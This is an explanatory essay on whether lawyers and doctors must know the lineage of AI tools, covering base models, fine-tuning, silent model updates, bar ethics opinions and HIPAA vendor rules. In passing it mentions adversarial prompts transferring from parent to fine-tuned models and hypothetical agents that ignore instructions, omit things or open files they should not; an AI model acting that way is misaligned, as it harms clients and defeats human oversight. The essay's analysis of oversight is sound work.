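# Whether lawyers and doctors must know the lineage of the AI they use

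## What an AI tool's lineage is, and where professional duties come from

The lineage of an AI model covers who trained it, which earlier model it was built from, what data it was trained on, and how it was later changed. Lawyers and doctors now use products that read contracts or write up consultations, and the model inside often comes from a company they have never dealt with. The vendor selling the product may have altered a model trained by a laboratory abroad and put it on someone else's servers. If the product misses a clause or drops an allergy from a note, the lawyer or doctor answers for the result. Whether they must also know which model the product uses and how it was trained is a separate question, and much of the relevant law predates these products.

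The answer also matters outside law and medicine. A gatekeeper is a private party who can prevent another's wrongdoing by withholding cooperation, as an auditor can by refusing to sign a company's accounts. If thousands of law firms and clinics investigated the models behind their tools and rejected the bad ones, they would be gatekeepers for AI. Their separate checks would amount to decentralized oversight, which is control by many users and buyers instead of by one regulator.

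### From training data to the professional's screen

A developer makes a language model by collecting a very large body of text and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts that text well. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. This general model can serve as a base model, the foundation for a product or another model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and alter. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API, a connection over which the customer's software sends text to the model and receives text back.

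A model's lineage includes both the models whose weights it builds on and the models whose outputs it was trained on. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as marked-up contracts, to change its behaviour. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then adds training, merges them with other weights, or stores them at lower numerical precision (quantization). Shared architecture or code does not count. A distilled model can start from fresh weights, so by that definition a vendor could truthfully deny that its model derives from another one, even if it was trained on the other model's answers.

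A fine-tuned model can inherit weaknesses from its parent model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial prompts, which are inputs crafted to make a model misbehave, work better on a fine-tuned model if attackers developed them against its parent rather than against an unrelated model.

The vendor puts ordinary software around the model. It writes standing instructions that go to the model with every request, and it usually adds a document search, which finds relevant passages in a database and inserts them alongside the user's question. It may also filter what goes in and out, and route easy requests to a cheaper model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides the whole system into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (instructions, search, filters, routing) and a surface layer (differences between, for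 example, the chat window and the API). A change in any layer can change what the user gets.

The choice of host, the company whose computers run the model, can also affect what a buyer gets under the same model name. Abraham and Bucknall found that, by default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Amazon's Bedrock service kept listing Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. Only one of seven hosts disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model.

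A provider can also keep a model's name in use after replacing the model. On October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) points out that Google disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses, so a customer watching only the responses would not have known. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects users and that the provider does not publicly disclose at all. Some changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one model while the API stayed the same.

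Facchini also had models judge startup pitches in which only the founder's name and university varied, and tested one OpenAI model, under the same dated name, in both September 2025 and September 2026. In the second test, the model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the preference was about four fifths as large, and the pattern of its other biases had shifted significantly. Facchini could not establish why. The public contracts of the six companies in the study did not promise a stable model, though privately negotiated ones may differ. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months' notice for the model in Facchini's test, without stating a reason. None of this applies to a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines,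 because the weights change only when that company changes them.

### Two invented tools

Two fictional products show how much these layers can differ. Redmargin is a contract-review tool for small law firms. Its vendor downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on several thousand annotated commercial contracts, wrote instructions for flagging unusual terms, and connected it to a search of each firm's precedents. The vendor runs everything on rented cloud servers. A lawyer uploads a supply agreement and gets a list of risky clauses with suggested redrafts.

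Wardnote drafts clinic notes. A tablet records the consultation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. The vendor sends the transcript to a large model, which it rents from the model's developer through an API. The model returns a draft note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The vendor wrote the instructions on format and content and pays the developer by the word, but it trained neither the model nor the speech-recognition software.

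Redmargin and Wardnote both have real counterparts. The legal software company Harvey says it built its Tenet model by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for long legal tasks. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that before Tenet, Harvey had for years routed customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an arrangement like Wardnote's rather than Redmargin's. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that Singapore General Hospital built a note-writing tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning it.

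| | Redmargin (lawyer) | Wardnote (doctor) |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | The contract, the flagged clauses, the suggested wording, the precedents found | The draft note, and the transcript if the vendor shows it |
| In the paperwork | Terms of sale, privacy terms, accuracy claims | The same, and an agreement on patient data |
| Only if the vendor tells | Name of the base model, the fine-tuning contracts, the instructions, the host | Name and version of the rented model, the instructions, how long recordings are kept |
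| Often hidden from the vendor too | The base model's training data, and whether its developer distilled it from another model | The same, and also the weights, the developer's filters, and changes behind the model's name |

Pressing the vendor will not fill in the bottom row. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated user may not know of risks that others built into a system. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components are used together, so no single supplier could have disclosed it. Public records can only partly help. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but they warn that such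 documents leave out private deals.

Vendors differ in how much they disclose about the models they build on. Harvey named its base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built on an earlier Kimi model, which became known only after Kimi employees examined the product. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, falls in between. Its launch announcement for a model called Thomson mentioned an open-source foundation without naming it, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, and the company's technology chief then told a reporter that the foundation was Alibaba's Qwen. In a company post, Thomson Reuters (2026) named the base as Snowdon, a model from Imperial College London, and said it had changed the root model many times and would continue to do so.

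### Four things a professional might have to know

A duty to "know your tools" conflates four kinds of knowledge that come from different sources, so it is too vague to test against any rule.

Who receives the data is a separate question from where the model came from. When a lawyer uploads a contract to Redmargin, the text goes to the vendor and its cloud host. A consultation recorded by Wardnote goes to the vendor and then to the model's developer. The professional learns who receives the data from contracts and privacy terms. People can easily confuse this with the model's origin, especially when the base model is Chinese, but a set of weights is a file, and running it on a server in Ohio does not in itself send anything to its developer.

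Another is performance, meaning how often the tool gets its job right. A professional can test this without knowing anything about the model, by running old contracts through Redmargin or by comparing Wardnote's drafts with what the patient said. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of note-writing tools, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. It also cites a simulated comparison of five products in which omissions made up about three quarters of the errors. A doctor reading a fluent draft can miss an omission more easily than a false statement.

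The third is lineage, and the evidence for it is the vendor's word, the base developer's publications and, sometimes, technical tests. A developer may publish a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, training data and test results.

The last is the model's alignment properties, meaning how far it does what its developers and users intend, including whether it is honest, stays within its instructions and has no hidden aims. An accuracy test on a hundred contracts may provide no evidence of this, since a model can do well on ordinary documents and still behave badly on an unusual one. The usual evidence is a system card, a developer's longer report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

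That evidence has a gap for both invented tools. Redmargin's vendor altered the model after its developer had tested it, so the developer's results may no longer hold. Real vendors may deliberately change these properties: SiliconANGLE reports that Thomson Reuters' training included "realigning the base model" with the company's own values. Wardnote's vendor didn't alter the model, but it cannot confirm that the model answering its requests is the one the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public way to confirm this at nine providers and found none, although seven of the nine published quantitative safety results. A single rater assigned their scores, and a co-author then checked the rater's evidence. The scores measure what outsiders can verify, not how careful the providers are internally.

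### Who imposes a duty, and who enforces it

Licensing rules apply most directly to the professional. In almost every American state, the rules for lawyers follow models drafted by the American Bar Association, but the state's highest court adopts them and can discipline or disbar a lawyer who breaks them. Under the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2005), a lawyer can be disciplined for breaking a rule that uses "shall", while a rule that uses "may" leaves the lawyer a choice. The comments printed under each rule offer guidance but add no obligations, and they do not have the court's approval. The difference between rules and comments matters for AI because the American Bar Association used a comment to address technological competence, a lawyer's duty to understand the benefits and risks of the technology used in practice. State medical boards license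 doctors and can restrict or revoke their licences.

Bar associations and disciplinary boards also publish ethics opinions, which apply the rules to new situations. Most of the detailed writing on lawyers and AI takes this form, and it usually has modest authority. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinions* (2025) page calls its opinions "advisory only" and names the state supreme court as the final arbiter. Minnesota's board considers its opinions to be interpretations that guide lawyers but do not bind the court. According to a research guide from Hofstra Law, opinions may be advisory, persuasive or binding, depending on the jurisdiction. A lawyer who ignores an advisory opinion has not broken a rule by doing so, but will have to justify that choice if the court later agrees with the opinion's reading of the rule.

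Statutes and regulations bind everyone they cover, and government agencies enforce them. The main one for Wardnote is HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It covers health information that identifies a patient, called protected health information. It applies to the clinic and to any business associate, meaning a company that handles this information for a health provider or insurer.

A client or patient who sues for negligence must show that the professional owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused harm. Licensing rules can affect such a case indirectly. Under Minnesota's rules, a violation should not by itself create a right to sue or a presumption of breach, but it "may be evidence of breach of the applicable standard of conduct."

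A contract can be more exact than any of these. A bank could require its law firm to name every model that processes the bank's documents, and the firm would have to disclose that lineage whatever the bar rules require. The firm can also carry out vendor due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a supplier and its product before and during use, and write the answers into the purchase agreement. If Redmargin's vendor promises in writing to give notice before changing the base model and fails to do so, the firm has a claim. But such a term exists only if someone asks for it, and only the parties can enforce it.

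### What "reasonable" does

General standards of conduct seldom list the facts a professional must know. They use the word "reasonable" and leave whoever judges the case to decide which facts the professional should have known. In Minnesota's rules, reasonable conduct is that of a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer, and a lawyer "reasonably should know" something if a lawyer of reasonable prudence and competence "would ascertain the matter in question." Under that definition, a lawyer who never asked has no excuse if a competent one would have asked, but is not at fault for not knowing what a competent lawyer would not have looked for or could not have found. The rules also presuppose that disciplinary bodies judge conduct on the facts as they stood at the time, and allow for the incomplete evidence on which lawyers often have to act.

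For Redmargin, this probably splits the question of lineage in two. Asking the vendor which base model it used takes only an email, but even the vendor may be unable to establish what text the original developer trained on. A reasonableness standard could therefore require professionals to ask about the base model and still excuse them for not knowing the training text.

Medicine's version of the standard is changing. American courts long judged doctors by custom, meaning what doctors in good standing ordinarily did. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" of the law influence judges, approved a new text on medical malpractice. It defines the standard as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (Nikolic, 2026, *Regarded as Competent*). Under this text, custom is evidence of the standard but no longer defines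 it. The text does not bind any court, and many states still instruct juries in terms of custom.

Suppose few clinics ask which model writes their notes. Under a custom standard, that fact largely clears the doctor who used Wardnote without asking. Under the new text, an expert could testify that competent doctors regard the usual practice as too lax, and a jury could agree. But if doctors generally see nothing wrong with not asking, the new text protects the defendant nearly as well as the old. Nikolic finds that the new text does not specify when professional acceptance stops protecting a practice despite evidence against it. He proposes that this protection should end once the evidence shows that the practice puts patients at a foreseeable risk that a competent doctor who knew the evidence and the other options would not take.

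*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, which deals mainly with Britain, argues that a clinician's obligations depend on what a human decision-maker can reasonably understand and act on, particularly when the system is opaque. A patient who blamed a doctor for not knowing Wardnote's lineage would therefore have to show that the doctor could have found it out and acted on it. Under Nikolic's proposal, the patient would also need evidence that a model's origin or training predictably changes what it does, in ways that a careful reader of the draft note would miss.

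## What the rules and ethics opinions tell lawyers to find out

The Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the American Bar Association's template for state rules, do not mention artificial intelligence. A lawyer's duty to investigate a tool like Redmargin comes from general rules on competence, confidentiality and supervision. When lawyers began sending work to outside contractors and storing files in the cloud, ethics committees worked out what those rules require of a buyer. Since late 2023 they have applied the same checks to generative AI, the kind that writes text.

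### Rules older than the tools

Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, which means the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the client's matter. In 2012 the ABA amended comment 8 to the rule to say that lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology." Washington's supreme court added the same words in 2016, according to the Washington State Bar Association's advisory opinion 202505, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025). A badly trained model could be one of these risks, but comment 8 does not list them, so someone would have to argue that it is.

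Rule 1.6(c) requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized disclosure of, or access to, client information. What is reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is, and how much the safeguards would cost or get in the way of the work. Most of the detailed questions in the AI opinions come from this rule, including where the data goes, how long the vendor keeps it, and who can see it. This is probably because lawyers can find the answers in a contract. The model's origin matters here only if it makes a leak more likely. That would be hard to show for Redmargin, which reads a document and returns text. It would be easier to show for an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as sending email on its own, because a model that ignores its instructions could send a client's file to the wrong person.

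Rule 5.3 requires supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyers' own obligations. Since 2012, the comments have extended this to outside providers, including internet storage services. Under comment 3, what counts as reasonable depends partly on "the education, experience and reputation of the nonlawyer." Applied to an AI model, those words would come close to requiring lawyers to know its lineage. But states disagree on whether a model counts as a nonlawyer. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (Formal Opinion 2026-01) treats AI as "a non-lawyer assistant." The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208) applies Rule 5.3 mainly to the company that supplies the chatbot. California's ethics committee instead treats supervising "technological agents" as part of the duty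 of competence.

The ABA had already advised lawyers on how to check the people to whom they outsource work. In Formal Opinion 08-451 (2008), its ethics committee suggested that lawyers check a contractor's references and background, and consider the security of its premises, its computer network and perhaps even its refuse disposal. The committee said that a lawyer hiring lawyers from another country should first assess whether their legal education was comparable to an American one. It thus treated a worker's training as evidence of how well the worker would perform, which is the closest thing to lineage in the older opinions.

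Formal Opinion 477R (2017), on securing client communications, contains a standard list of vendor checks. The lawyer checks the vendor's references and credentials, security policies, hiring practices, confidentiality agreements and system for detecting conflicts of interest, and whether a court would be available to enforce the contract. The list has no separate item on the education of the vendor's workers.

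### How the ABA applied vendor checks to generative AI

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its main statement on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion requires lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding" of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use, but not to become experts. In the section on supervision, the committee repeated the vendor checks from 477R almost item by item and said they also apply to AI providers and tools. It added checks from earlier opinions on cloud storage: a lawyer should investigate the tool's reliability and security, find out whether it retains what users submit, and make sure the vendor must report a breach.

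Some of these checks fit AI models poorly. For example, a model has no hiring practices. The nearest equivalent is presumably the vendor's choice of base model and training data, but the committee did not draw that comparison or include the 2008 question about where a worker trained.

In the guidance, "training" usually refers to future training on what users enter, rather than the training that produced the model. Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from what its users type, and a boilerplate clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The Alabama State Bar's checklist includes a tool's "data-retention and training policies", and its opinion says elsewhere that consumer products may train on users' inputs while enterprise versions typically promise not to. A lawyer could satisfy the checklist item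 without knowing where the model came from.

Opinion 512 discusses a model's original training data when explaining why these tools make mistakes. If the "quality, breadth, and sources" of that data are limited, outdated or biased, the results may be unreliable, incomplete or discriminatory. The committee told lawyers to verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, but did not tell them to ask vendors about the data.

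Lawyers may acquire a reasonable understanding of the tool themselves or draw on someone who knows it. They may also consult a colleague or outside expert who has read the terms of use. Relying on others makes the duty easier for small firms to meet. But the committee did not specify what the expert should examine beyond the tool's capabilities, limitations and terms, so a two-partner firm could hire a consultant to evaluate Redmargin and never learn which base model it uses.

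One example in the opinion closely resembles Redmargin. A lawyer wants AI summaries of many long contracts. If the lawyer has manually compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer need not reread all the contracts. The committee also allowed less checking for tools designed for legal work, particularly when the lawyer's past experience gives a reasonable basis for trusting the results. Both allowances depend on the tool still being the one the lawyer tested. But vendors change their models. Thomson Reuters has acknowledged changing the model beneath its own product many times, and a lawyer who does not hear of such a change will keep relying on a test of the old model.

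### Training data and data sources in the state texts

Washington's opinion is the most direct about training. Lawyers there must judge whether a tool suits the task, and depending on the circumstances this "may include an assessment of how the tool was trained" and of whether the training data could influence the results. Lawyers must recognise when that assessment is needed. A lawyer using Redmargin on ordinary supply agreements could probably skip it, but one using it on contracts under Quebec law would have an obvious reason to ask whether the vendor's several thousand training contracts included any.

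The opinion's worked examples suggest that the Washington State Bar Association was concerned with failures other than not knowing a model's lineage. In one, Amanda, an associate, enters client information into a research tool without investigating its capabilities and limitations, and accepts its results. In another, Anne, a partner, adopts a tool after her firm's IT department has researched its confidentiality protections. The association faults Anne for training her staff badly and barely reading a motion before filing it, but not for failing to ask whose model the tool used.

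Washington also sorts tools by their contracts. One group is "open-source consumer products", and another is legal and business products that come with promises of confidentiality. The opinion's consumer examples are a web chatbot and smart speakers, so "open-source" here seems to mean open to the public. Redmargin, which uses an open-weight model, would fall in the business group because it is a legal product with a confidentiality clause, and the classification doesn't depend on the model.

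California's wording is stronger and less clear. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) put a revised guide to AI before the State Bar's trustees in May 2026, and they approved it. Before using an AI system for legal services, an attorney "must" develop a reasonable understanding of its "capabilities, data sources, limitations, and material risks and benefits." "Data sources" could mean the text the system learned from. But the passage on agents refers to "the data sources it may access", which means files and databases, and includes "retrieval mechanisms" among the things to understand. The text fits either reading. Under the second, the lawyer has to know which precedents Redmargin searches but can ignore what its base model was trained on.

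The California guide's section on confidentiality also says that reasonable efforts "require more than reliance on generalized marketing assurances." This requirement concerns how a product collects, uses, stores and discloses information, so a lawyer who accepts a vendor's claims about accuracy or origin does not breach it.

Alabama's ethics opinion has the firmest statement on due diligence. Choosing a tool without evaluating its accuracy or data-retention policies may itself be a failure of competence. Using a tool without "basic due diligence" on how it works and what errors it is likely to make also falls short of Rule 1.1. The state's bar recommends reviewing published accuracy rates and known error patterns first. It also wants lawyers to record which tool they used, the date, the task, the output and the steps they took to verify it. The record need not include the model or its version.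 If a bad update reached Redmargin in March, the firm could list the affected matters only if the vendor could say which model was running on each date. A National Law Review commentary calls the opinion "a practical roadmap for AI governance" and draws eight steps from it. The steps include procedures for vendor due diligence and an inventory of approved tools, but no inventory of the models those tools run on.

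Both states expect lawyers to reassess AI tools as the tools change. Alabama's lawyers must periodically reassess their tools, "including updates to training data." In California, competence includes periodic reassessment because systems evolve "through updates or model changes." A lawyer can reassess on a fixed schedule without being told when a model changes. But if the lawyer tests a tool each January and the vendor switches base models in February, the firm may rely on an outdated test for most of the year. Asking the vendor for notice of changes would solve this, but neither state tells lawyers to do so.

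### Oregon and the companies behind the vendor

The Oregon State Bar's opinion comes closest to requiring lawyers to identify a base model. It advises due diligence on the chatbot and its vendor, and adds that a software product may rely on products from other vendors, which "should also be considered as part of the due diligence." The purpose is to decide whether the lawyer can use the product, "including other underlying products", consistently with their ethical duties. The opinion also calls for due diligence beyond the vendor's own policies, because the vendor may use another business's software "as its foundation" or connect to other software through APIs.

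A language model that a vendor rents or downloads easily fits that description, and it is hard to consider a product without knowing what it is. But the Oregon bar's reason in the later passage is confidentiality, because client information may end up with companies not named in the vendor's policies. That reason applies fully to a tool like Wardnote, which sends every request to another company's model. It does not apply to Redmargin's base model, whose developer receives none of the client's data. The earlier passage rests on competence and is not limited in this way. Under it, an Oregon lawyer considering Redmargin should probably ask about the base model, although a vendor's written assurance that the whole product is suitable might be enough.

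The opinion is about chatbots for marketing and client intake, so it does not directly address contract review. But NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that some of the opinion's conditions, such as understanding how a tool works, apply to AI tools generally. An earlier Oregon State Bar paper on lawyers' use of AI (2025) called for due diligence on "AI tools and vendors" without limiting it to chatbots.

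### Agents and their "core values"

Alabama's opinion is the only one of these texts to discuss alignment properties at any length. It reports the view of "some experts" that building "core values" into agents can make their results more reliable, and it reprints ten proposed commandments by Steven Cordero, which the law firm Akerman published in December 2025. Under these commandments, a legal agent would not be dishonest or deceptive, impersonate a human being, or use nonpublic information unless the attorney expressly directed it to. It would carry out the attorney's instructions unless they conflicted with the other commandments. A developer's alignment tests try to measure honesty and staying within instructions.

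The Alabama State Bar does not make these commandments a condition for using an agent. It follows Cordero in warning that embedded values alone will not ensure compliance, and concludes that attorney oversight will always be critical. It advises lawyers to define in writing what the agent may do, require a human check before it acts, audit its logs, and ask vendors "what safeguards and audit trails" their agents have. A vendor could answer that question by describing permissions and logging. The Bar does not advise lawyers to ask whether anyone tested the model for deception, or what they found.

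Elsewhere, bar associations have mostly dealt with uncertainty about agents by restricting what agents may do. In California, a lawyer must understand how autonomous an agent is and when it may act unprompted, and an attorney must approve any document before it goes to a court. The Oregon bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for a chatbot's autonomous actions. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a proposed Florida advisory opinion would tell lawyers never to let agents take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for the attorney's own judgment. The opinion also warns that each task a lawyer delegates to an agent has its own risks, and that lawyers who fail to understand them can break the law or ethics rules.

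An approval step works whatever the model's origin, so a lawyer who uses one has less need to know about alignment testing. But the lawyer must notice what is wrong with the action the agent proposes, and the approval screen may not show that the agent has left something out or has already read files it should not have opened.

Florida's proposal is not yet in force. The Florida Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on it in the week of December 7, 2026, and Robert expects any final vote in the spring. The bar's existing opinion, 24-1 of January 2024, remains in place. It tells lawyers to research a program's policies on data retention, data sharing and self-learning, all of which concern the client's information.

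### New York's guidelines and California's pending comments

On October 31, 2026, the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One guideline covers bias, reliability and "consequential uses", two cover confidentiality, and others cover vendors and agents. Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that the association's aims include reducing bias and keeping legal decisions "in human hands." No guideline has a title about a model's origin or testing, and the glossary defines large language models and hallucinations but not base models, training data or fine-tuning. The commentary, which runs to nearly twenty pages on competence alone, could still contain advice on lineage. *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), by the compliance vendor Captain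 Compliance, explains that the guidelines advise New York lawyers but do not amend the state's Rules of Professional Conduct.

California may go further and put AI into the official comments to its rules. In August 2025 the state's supreme court directed the State Bar to consider doing so and to address AI agents. The bar's ethics committee drafted comments to six rules and took public feedback until May 4, 2026. It revised some of the drafts in June and took a second round of feedback until August 6. According to Mohebbi and Brewer, the committee must still bring the comments to the Board of Trustees, and the supreme court must adopt any rule change before it takes effect.

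The proposed comments address lineage more narrowly than the guidance they grew out of. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a new comment on competence under which lawyers must exercise professional judgment over all aspects of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. The description does not mention "data sources" or model changes. A new comment on confidentiality would have lawyers consider "the nature and operation of the technology", including security and whether data is "retained or used for model training." This again concerns the client's data going into a model. If California adopts the comments in this form, the possible reference to training data will remain only in the advisory guide.

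### The texts compared

The table shows whether each text tells lawyers to find out the four things a professional might have to know. "Yes" means the text directs or advises lawyers to find the thing out, and "partly" means it covers only some aspects or circumstances. The New York entries are based on the subjects of its guidelines, and the Florida entries on Robert's account of the proposal.

| Text | Who receives the data | Performance | Lineage | Alignment properties |
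|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Yes: terms of use, retention, learning from inputs | Yes: capabilities, limitations, tests on samples | Partly: training data as a cause of errors | No |
| Washington State Bar Association, 202505 | Yes: contract terms and how the vendor uses data | Yes: suitability for the task | Partly: how the tool was trained, if circumstances call for it | No |
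| Alabama State Bar, 2026-01 | Yes: retention and use of inputs | Yes: accuracy rates, error patterns | Partly: updates to training data | Partly: safeguards in agents |
| Oregon State Bar, 2026-208 | Yes: including companies behind the vendor | Yes: how the chatbot responds | Partly: other vendors' underlying products | No: approval of agents' actions instead |
| California Practical Guidance (2026) | Yes: beyond marketing assurances | Yes: capabilities, common failures | Partly: "data sources", model changes | Partly: when an agent may act unprompted |
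| California proposed comments | Yes: retention, security, use for training | Partly: judgment over outputs, checking citations | No | No |
| New York State Bar Association (October 2026) | Subject covered | Subject covered | No guideline on it | No guideline on it |
| Florida proposal on agents | Partly: privilege in clients' own AI chats | Partly: the risks of each delegated task | None reported | None reported: some tasks off limits |

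The ABA, Alabama and California texts cover data handling, reliability and, to a degree, training data. With the small exception of Alabama's question about safeguards, they do not direct lawyers to identify the base model or examine its alignment testing. Oregon's phrase "underlying products", however, plausibly includes the base model. No text in the table clearly directs a lawyer to read a system card or ask for the results of alignment tests.

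Published criticism of the guidance raises other problems. The law firm Katten wrote in *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* that Opinion 512 "may raise as many questions as it answers." Zuva, which sells contract-analysis AI and so has a commercial interest, expects many lawyers to find the opinion's confidentiality section problematic. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a New York City Bar Association committee wants a national framework within the Model Rules, which would replace some of this variety with a common standard. In Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026), Cathy Gellis asks whether lawyers' use of AI complies with the conduct rules at all.

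### Whether "reasonable understanding" already includes lineage

Most of these texts are advisory, but the duties they interpret bind lawyers. *Before You Prompt*, from the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, makes this point about Florida's opinion. A disciplinary board could therefore decide that Rule 1.1 already requires a lawyer to ask about the base model, even though no committee has put it that way.

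The case for such a duty can start with the ABA committee's explanation that a tool's reliability depends on the quality and sources of its training data. If lawyers must understand a tool's limitations, they need to know something about that data. Otherwise they know that mistakes will occur but have little idea where to expect them. Redmargin might do well on American supply contracts and badly on leases because its vendor fine-tuned it on supply contracts. A lawyer could find this out by asking the vendor before using the tool on a client's lease.

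The contract-summary example gives a better argument. Opinion 512 lets a lawyer read less if a test has shown the tool to be accurate, but the test is evidence only about the model tested. To keep relying on the result, the lawyer needs some assurance that the vendor has not replaced that model. This argument depends only on the possibility that a different model might perform differently, not on any theory of how training shapes behaviour. Alabama and California call for reassessment after changes for the same reason.

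The older advice on outsourcing also supports asking how an AI tool was trained. If a lawyer should ask where a foreign contractor studied law before sending over a client's contracts, it seems odd to ask nothing about the training of software that does the same work. Emailing the vendor also takes little effort compared with the checks on encryption, hiring and refuse disposal that the bar already suggests.

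However, the committees listed retention periods, security policies, vendor credentials and conflict checks as particular facts to find out. They could have asked about the base model in one more line, but only Oregon's committee came close. They also describe a practical kind of understanding. Alabama's summary of Opinion 512 calls for lawyers to understand a tool's functions, limits and known risks, and how its output can go wrong. A lawyer can learn much of this from testing and published accuracy rates without knowing the model's name.

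The base model's name might not help much anyway. If Redmargin's vendor replied that it used a version of Qwen, a small-firm lawyer still would not know whether Redmargin misses caps on liability, and would have to run old contracts through it to find out. California's ethics committee concedes that even for the people who create these products "there is a lack of clarity as to how it works", so it can hardly expect buyers to predict a tool's behaviour from its lineage. It would also be hard to defend disciplining a lawyer for not asking a question that appears in no rule, and at most by implication in one advisory opinion about chatbots, because the lawyer would not have had fair notice.

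These texts do not require every lawyer to learn the lineage of every AI tool. The argument that lawyers should ask because it takes only an email would also require them to ask hundreds of other easy questions about any piece of software. Whether a model's origin is itself a "risk" in the sense of comment 8 depends on how well origin predicts behaviour, which has to be tested by experiment.

But the reply does not address the argument from testing. A lawyer who reads every contract in full and uses Redmargin as a second check probably does not breach Rule 1.1 by not knowing its base model. A lawyer is in a weaker position if they tested Redmargin in January, stopped reading the contracts in full because it did well, and never asked whether the vendor had since changed the model. If the tool then missed a clause in October, Opinion 512's allowance for less checking would be a poor defence,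 because the lawyer could not show that they had tested the same tool in January.

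## What HIPAA makes health providers ask of AI vendors

Most bar guidance on AI vendors is advisory, but the equivalent rules for health providers are binding federal regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces them under HIPAA. The Privacy Rule limits how organisations use and disclose protected health information. The Security Rule, which HHS first published in 2003 and last revised in 2013, requires them to protect that information when it is electronic.

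### Who the rules cover

HIPAA applies to "covered entities". *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, defines these as health plans, billing clearinghouses, and providers who send health information electronically in certain transactions, such as insurance claims. The clinic that uses Wardnote is covered if it bills insurers electronically. A doctor who owns a practice may personally be a covered entity, but a doctor employed by a clinic is part of its workforce, and the clinic has the duty to vet vendors.

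A company becomes a business associate when it "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information on a covered entity's behalf. A subcontractor that does this for a business associate is a business associate too. Wardnote's vendor qualifies because it receives the recordings, and the developer of the rented model qualifies because it receives the transcripts. A cloud host generally qualifies even if it stores only encrypted data it cannot read, according to *HIPAA and AI in 2026*, a summary by the IT company ITECS of HHS guidance.

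Law firms can also be business associates, because the definition covers legal services that involve patient information. If a firm defending a hospital uploads patient records to Redmargin, Redmargin's vendor becomes the firm's subcontractor under HIPAA. In each case, the company's status depends on whether it handles patient data, regardless of whether it built the model.

### What the contract must contain

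The eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* lets a clinic give electronic patient data to a vendor acting as its business associate only after the clinic obtains "satisfactory assurances" that the vendor will safeguard it. The clinic must record these assurances in a written contract that commits the vendor to follow the Security Rule, report security incidents, and make its subcontractors sign contracts with the same commitments.

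The Privacy Rule also requires the contract to set out how the vendor may use and disclose the data (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The vendor must help the clinic correct records and account for disclosures, and must give HHS access to its records on the use of patient data (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018).

Wardnote's vendor therefore signs a contract with the clinic, and the model's developer signs one with the vendor. The clinic doesn't need a contract with the developer, because the Security Rule expressly excuses covered entities from obtaining assurances from subcontractors. The required terms don't oblige the vendor to name its subcontractors or to give notice before replacing one, so a clinic could have a fully compliant contract and not know whose model processes its transcripts.

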